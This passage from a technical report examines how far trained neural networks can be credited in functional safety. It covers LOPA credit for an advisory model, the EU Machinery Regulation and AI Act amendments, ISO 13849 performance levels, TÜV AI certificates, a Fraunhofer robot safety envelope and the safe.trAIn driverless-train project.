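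Havtil's guidelines name DNV-RP-A203 as one way to qualify new technology. According to Markussen and colleagues, it gives little guidance on software because DNV wrote it mainly for physical components. The newer DNV-RP-0671 covers the assurance of AI-enabled systems and draws on a project in which oil companies, suppliers and universities studied how to introduce new subsea technology safely. OGV Energy reported that DNV has published nine new or updated recommended practices for industrial AI, covering data, sensors, algorithms and digital twins. The practices are voluntary. Markussen and colleagues found no AI guidelines specific to the petroleum industry in 2024 and urged companies to write some together, so that each company doesn't have to build its argument from scratch.

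In Britain, the Institution of Engineering and Technology published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* in 2024. The working group included former inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive and the nuclear regulator, and a Ministry of Defence laboratory funded the work. The guidance covers ten topics, from hazard analysis to maintenance, and is meant to complement the standards. It acknowledges a gap between AI methods and conventional good practice, which developers have to close with other safety arguments, and warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law. A plant could use the guidance to plan a safety argument, but it would be a weak basis for claiming a 0.1 probability of failure on demand in a LOPA.

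In its 2025 position paper, *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation*, the International Society of Automation (the parent body of ISA 84) describes industrial AI as immature, with "no well-established assurance regime and a lack of clear standards". The paper calls for such standards but proposes no rules for crediting AI toward a safety integrity level.

The presentation by Myklebust and colleagues has no formal standing either, but one of them, Lundteigen, belongs to the team that maintains IEC 61511, so it gives some indication of how people close to the standard see the matter. Myklebust and colleagues mostly suggest using AI as an assistant, for instance to find conflicting assumptions in hazard analyses or to convert safety requirements into machine-readable form. Flehmig also proposes extending TR 5469's architecture for models in operation. One component monitors for drift, another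 retrains the model offline, and a supervisor controls both. He prefers a person as supervisor, to build trust in the application, though research on automation suggests that people find this kind of job demanding.

### Harm from a model without credit

According to the research that Markussen and colleagues summarise, the more capable and complex a system becomes, the less able people are to understand its limits and monitor it reliably. They start to assume that everything is fine, or that the system is probably right, and they lose track of the process. Eventually they may approve whatever the system proposes. If a situation then arises that was missing from the model's training data, there may be no alarm.

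An advisory model can raise the risk at a plant even if the LOPA gives it no credit. Suppose a blocked outlet threatens the tank 0.1 times a year. The analysts assign a failure probability of 0.1 to the operators' response to a high-pressure alarm, 0.01 to the relief valve and 0.1 to the instrumented function. The tank is then expected to burst 10⁻⁵ times a year, which is the most the owner tolerates. The plant later installs an advisory model that predicts the pressure for the next ten minutes. After two years of good predictions, the operators start checking the model's display before they act on an alarm. If the display stays normal during a real build-up and they therefore respond too late half of the time, their failure probability is 0.5 instead of 0.1. The expected burst frequency rises to five times the owner's limit, but the LOPA table still shows 10⁻⁵ a year.

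One error can also affect several entries. If the same model recommends settings that double the number of build-ups, the rate rises to ten times the target. Both effects come from the same error in how the model represents the process, so its output is most likely to give operators false reassurance in the situations its recommendations have caused. This is worse in a plant that an optimiser runs close to its limits, because small deviations are particularly hard for people to notice.

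Keeping a human in charge of the final decision, the usual remedy, does not restore independence if that person relies on the model's output. Markussen and colleagues suggest comparing the model's results with those of a tool that doesn't use AI. They also think operators benefit more from understanding the process deeply than from understanding the algorithm. In some cases, they expect a plant to need more sensors, more advanced logic and automatic shutdown where a person used to press the button, so installing an advisory model can require a better conventional safety system.

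A plant can measure the model's effect on its operators before it decides. In a training simulator, an instructor can stage pressure build-ups while the model's display stays normal, and count how often the operators respond to the alarm in time. If they fail in more than one case in ten, the plant cannot justify a credit of 0.1 for their response when the model is wrong.

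## Machinery and rail in law and in assessment practice

A process plant decides largely for itself whether to credit a learned model, but a company that sells machines in the European Union may have to convince an outside body first. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, refers explicitly to machine learning. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a product conformity consultancy. The Regulation covers the factory camera but excludes cars and trains, except for machinery mounted on them.

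### When a notified body must assess the network

The Machinery Regulation lists essential health and safety requirements but sets no SILs. Manufacturers of most machines may assess compliance themselves. A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that must instead be assessed by a notified body, a third party designated by a member state. Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such a system built in.

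In this law, a safety component is something a supplier places on the market separately, and it can be software alone. A company that sells the camera and its network to many factories is therefore selling a safety component. If a machine builder trains a network for its own machine, the category for built-in systems applies instead. That category excludes systems that a supplier has already placed on the market separately, so a builder who buys an assessed camera doesn't need a second assessment of the network. The builder still has to show that the camera suits the machine.

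According to EU-OSHA, the annexes include three procedures that involve a notified body. In a type-examination, the body examines the design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then ensures that every copy matches. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing. In unit verification, the body examines an individual machine.

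After a type-examination, the manufacturer must tell the notified body about changes that could affect conformity, so a network retrained on images of new overalls would have to go back to that body. Full quality assurance looks more convenient for a supplier who retrains often, but it relies more on the supplier's procedures, and good procedures are weaker evidence for a network than for a conventional program.

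To be listed under the Regulation, a category must present a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards (European standards that a manufacturer can follow to gain a presumption of conformity) or uncertainty in the methods for assessing a new technology's risk. The Commission can move a category to the less strict part of the list. Like TR 5469's class III, the listing reflects what engineers currently know how to assess and could change if they learned more.

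### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

The camera network learned during development and no longer changes. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", which leaves open whether the term covers such a model or only one that continues to learn in use.

The Regulation's general principles, as quoted by IBF Solutions, support the narrow reading. They require a risk assessment to include hazards that may arise during the machine's lifetime from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen network will not evolve in this way. The plain meaning of "self-evolving" also supports the narrow reading.

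However, the reasons for putting machine learning on the list apply equally to frozen networks. Like networks that learn in use, they lack harmonised standards and settled methods of risk assessment. The narrow reading would also leave little for notified bodies to assess, since TR 5469 permits learning in use only where the AI is isolated from the safety function.

The camera would probably need a notified body on either reading. The less strict part of the list includes protective devices that detect the presence of people, whatever technology they use. Their manufacturers may assess them without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and a supplier could hardly show this for a neural network today. The dispute matters more for a network that is not a protective device, such as one that limits the force of a robot's grip.

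### What the law asks of the network

The Machinery Regulation has some requirements specific to self-evolving systems. These systems must not make the machine act outside its defined task and range of movement, and it must remain possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems of this kind must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

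These records would help an investigator after an accident, but they can't establish the network's miss rate. At ten entries an hour, the camera would record at most 87,600 people in a year. Even if someone checked every entry and found no misses, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate would be about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per person, about 340 times the SIL 2 limit.

A second provision fits neural networks badly. If authorities need the source code or programming logic to check conformity, the manufacturer must supply it on a reasoned request. The Regulation defines source code as software written in a programming language so that humans can understand it. The parameters of a trained network are not source code under this definition, and reading the code that multiplies them would not show why the network failed to detect a worker. An authority would learn more from the training images and test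 results, but it is unclear whether it could demand them as "programming logic".

The legal definition of a safety function also covers more than the functions credited with risk reduction. It includes any function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A network that warns workers before they reach the scanner's stopping zone may well qualify, even though the designer calls it advisory and claims no risk reduction for it in the SIL calculation.

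### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU laws and requires third-party assessment. Until July 2026, machine builders faced both this law and the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act's annex where sector laws take precedence. Only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply to machinery directly. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

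The Commission still has to write requirements into the Machinery Regulation that match the AI Act's obligations. According to a note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must reflect risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

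| AI safety component in | Main source of the rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gas, water, heating or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| A passenger lift or similar product | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with the AI additions by 2 August 2028 |
| A train or car | Sector law, which will take up the AI Act's requirements | No common date |

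For about 18 months, notified bodies may therefore have to assess camera networks to which the additional AI requirements do not yet apply. A supplier who gets a certificate in 2027 will probably have to revise the documents in 2028.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The recitals, which explain the law's aims, exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience. But the definition still covers components whose failure or malfunction endangers health and safety. A network that sets a robot arm's speed to save time has no safety purpose, but it may still count as a safety component because a wrong speed could injure somebody.

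None of these provisions limits how often a network may miss a person. An assessor has to find that limit in the machinery standards.

### ISO 13849, IEC 62061 and B11.TR10

ISO 13849 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 62061 uses SILs up to SIL 3. Both define their levels by the permitted rate of dangerous failure per hour, so the two scales correspond.

| PL | PFH | Corresponding SIL |
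|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

The camera-based stop function would need PL d. ISO 13849 makes PL d easy to reach with conventional parts because it offers a small set of standard architectures. In the architecture designers usually choose for PL d, no single fault may disable the safety function. Two cameras with two computers would meet this requirement for hardware faults.

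If both computers run the same network, both will miss the worker in the floor-coloured coat, and the standard's check for shared failures may not prevent this. The check is a scoring table on which a design needs 65 points out of 100. Diverse technology earns 20 points, and the rest are for measures such as separate wiring, trained designers and protection against electrical interference. A design with two identical networks could therefore pass with up to 80 points. The table works reasonably well for relays and cables, but it doesn't measure whether two networks miss the same people.

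IEC 62061 refers to IEC 61508 for complex programmable devices, and ISO 13849 does the same for embedded software at PL e. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) described IEC 62061 as just as rigid about AI as the software part of IEC 61508. A machine builder can use either standard for the contactors, the safety controller and the camera's hardware, but neither gives a method for showing that a trained model is good enough.

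The American report B11.TR10, published in 2020, addresses the model more directly. According to StandICT.eu's *B11.TR10-2020*, it gives guidance on applying functional safety principles when AI programming is used for machine safety. It also aims to improve communication between safety engineers, who know the machine's hazards, and data scientists, who know the model's limits. For example, a data scientist may be satisfied with 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the safety engineer needs to know how many people the model will fail to detect in a week. Because the report is only guidance, an assessor can't certify a PL or SIL against it alone.

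ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, relates machine learning to ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment for machinery. IBF Solutions reports that the technical report's contents also appear in the draft of the new ISO 12100, which considers unintended self-developing behaviour as part of risk assessment. This helps a builder identify what could go wrong. Risk assessment also determines which performance level a function needs, but somebody still has to show that the network reaches that level before it can be credited.

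### What published certificates cover

As with cars, an announcement that a product with AI is certified may not concern the trained model. Infineon's *AURIX™ TC4x microcontrollers for embedded AI application development receive safety assessment* describes a chip whose AI accelerator, the hardware that speeds up a model's calculations, complies with ASIL D. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, assessed the chip family against its own framework, which draws on ISO/PAS 8800. Neither the ASIL D claim nor this assessment covers the models that customers may load onto the chip, such as those for managing batteries or detecting sirens. The certificate for Andes's processor also concerns hardware.

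TensorRT's certification covers the conversion program, not the models it converts. A certificate for a monitor would be more useful if the monitor checked the hazard directly, as the pressure limit on the tank does, because the certificate would then support the safety claim without relying on the model.

None of these certificates or assessments assigns a SIL, PL or ASIL to a trained model. An assessor may still have accepted one, because manufacturers need not publish their certificates or the reports behind them. But a designer who wants to credit the camera network has no published precedent here to follow. If a supplier offers a certificate for such a network, the buyer should ask for the version of the trained parameters, the operating conditions and the permitted miss rate. A certificate that states none of these probably covers something other than the trained model.

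### The joint TÜV programme

The TÜV organisations, which test and certify products in Germany and elsewhere, have developed a joint certification programme for AI. It lets a company demonstrate which quality and safety requirements its AI system meets in a specific use. In September 2026, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* announced the programme for the end of the year. On 26 November, TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced that regular operation would begin in 2027.

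Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes the three certificates on offer:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for AI outside the high-risk area.
- **AI Risk Coverage** examines the risks of a specific use and, through documents and site visits, how the provider limits them.
- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties, such as robustness to unexpected inputs.

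The camera network would need more than the Core Check, since a network that stops a dangerous machine is unlikely to count as low-risk. AI Assurance comes closest to what a SIL assessor wants. If its tests included 10,000 independent and realistic entries by people, and the network detected everyone, the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate would be 3 × 10⁻⁴, 3,000 times the limit of one in ten million. The certificate could therefore be deserved and still provide only a small part of the evidence for SIL 2.

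The certificates are also not SILs, because they cover an AI system rather than a complete safety function, and the published descriptions of the programme contain no failure rate or integrity level. The pilot partners were the software company Phnx Alpha, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, and their experience is meant to inform the final criteria. Hesse expects a certificate to make clearer which properties have been tested, but not to guarantee that the AI is free of errors.

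Individual TÜV companies have their own programmes. TÜV SÜD has a mark for low-risk AI, whose first uses include software that adjusts sliding doors to save energy. Its tests consider energy efficiency, robustness, data handling and functional safety, according to Valve World Expo's *New TÜV SÜD Certification Mark for Low Risk AI*. One example is a group of mobile robots that coordinate their routes in a factory. If conventional scanners stop the robots, the routing software can be useful and certified even though no part of the safety claim depends on it. TÜV AUSTRIA's white paper, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, combines technical practice with the requirements of the EU law. A developer could use it to prepare for an assessment, but a SIL would still require evidence specific to the safety function.

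### An envelope around a robot's controller

Fraunhofer IKS designed a safety architecture for the Japanese manufacturer Hitachi, aiming to make an unreliable learned controller dependable. The work ran from August 2024 to March 2025, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026). A simulated robot arm had to carry a workpiece to a target while a worker entered its workspace in different ways. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the program that plans the arm's path, but this training did not guarantee that the paths would be safe.

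According to the English account, Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, the team began with a general list of AI risk factors and examined how each could affect this robot. For the factors that remained, it chose measures that protect the planner, monitor it or check its results while the robot is running. Together these measures form the "AI Safety Envelope", which the institute presents as an implementation of the architectures in TR 5469.

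The researchers ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and in how many the robot completed its task. Each measure increased the share of safe scenarios, and the combination did better than any measure alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely on its own, but the institute judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

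These results support combining different safeguards, but the published accounts give neither the safety rates nor a SIL. The number of scenarios would also limit any claim. Even if all 10,000 had ended safely, the result would be compatible with an underlying rate of three dangerous outcomes per 10,000 scenarios. If a worker entered the space ten times an hour, that rate would mean 3 × 10⁻³ dangerous outcomes per hour, 300 times the upper limit for SIL 1.

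A manufacturer could make more progress by building the envelope around a conventional speed limit or barrier function and proving that it works, instead of testing the whole system statistically. If a certified laser scanner located the worker, the learned planner could then do the productive work without safety credit.

### Driverless trains and safe.trAIn

Driverless metros have run for decades without learned obstacle detection. Their tracks run through tunnels or behind fences, and many stations have platform doors, so operators keep people off the line rather than relying on trains to detect them. A regional railway can't fence off hundreds of kilometres of track that includes level crossings, so if it removes the driver, it needs another way to detect obstacles on the line ahead.

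Rail standards have offered little help with this. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* included EN 50128, then the railway software standard, among those as rigid about AI as IEC 61508. Its examples of AI for railways, such as controlling the heaters on points to save energy and detecting faults in sensitive components, were much easier tasks than watching for people on the track.

The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, began in 2022 and took on this task for regional trains. Its safety argument starts from the operating conditions: the type of line, the weather, the light and the objects that may appear. The developers then work through a list of known machine learning weaknesses, such as unrepresentative data and poor robustness. For each one, they set a verifiable requirement, take measures against the weakness and collect evidence that the measures worked.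 The safety case combines these results with conventional railway safety work. The project also designed a development process in which the team repeats the relevant assurance work when it changes the model.

This resembles AMLAS, except that much of the argument is organised around a list of weaknesses. The list makes a team less likely to forget a familiar problem and helps an assessor see which evidence belongs to which weakness. But it can't show that no weakness is missing, and evidence that addresses every listed weakness doesn't give a failure rate. The project provides a method and a worked argument for a driverless regional train, which an operator would still have to use to get approval for a particular train and line.

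Long stopping distances make it difficult to detect people on the track in time. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 550 metres to stop. At that distance, a person half a metre wide is between three and four pixels wide in the image from a camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. A lens with a 10-degree view increases this to about 21 pixels, but the track may leave its field of view on a curve. Human drivers also have trouble at this distance, and often can't stop in time even when they see the person.

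Comparing a learned detector with a human driver could make the required level easier to reach. Signalling needs SIL 4 because it keeps trains apart, but the detector need not replace signalling. It takes over a task that drivers now perform without any SIL, and European rail rules allow an applicant to justify a risk by comparing it with an accepted reference system. Suppose that once in 10,000 operating hours a train meets an obstacle it could still stop for, and that drivers react too late in one of every 20 such cases. Demands then come less than once a year, and a detector as good as the driver needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.05, within the SIL 1 band.

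Detecting 59 independent obstacles without a miss would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. Engineers could stage that many tests, but they would have to justify their choice of obstacles, weather and curves. False alarms would be the harder problem. At ten frames a second, the detector examines 360 million frames between genuine obstacles, and every unnecessary emergency stop can throw standing passengers to the floor. If the operator reduces these stops by making the detector less sensitive, the 59-obstacle test must be repeated.
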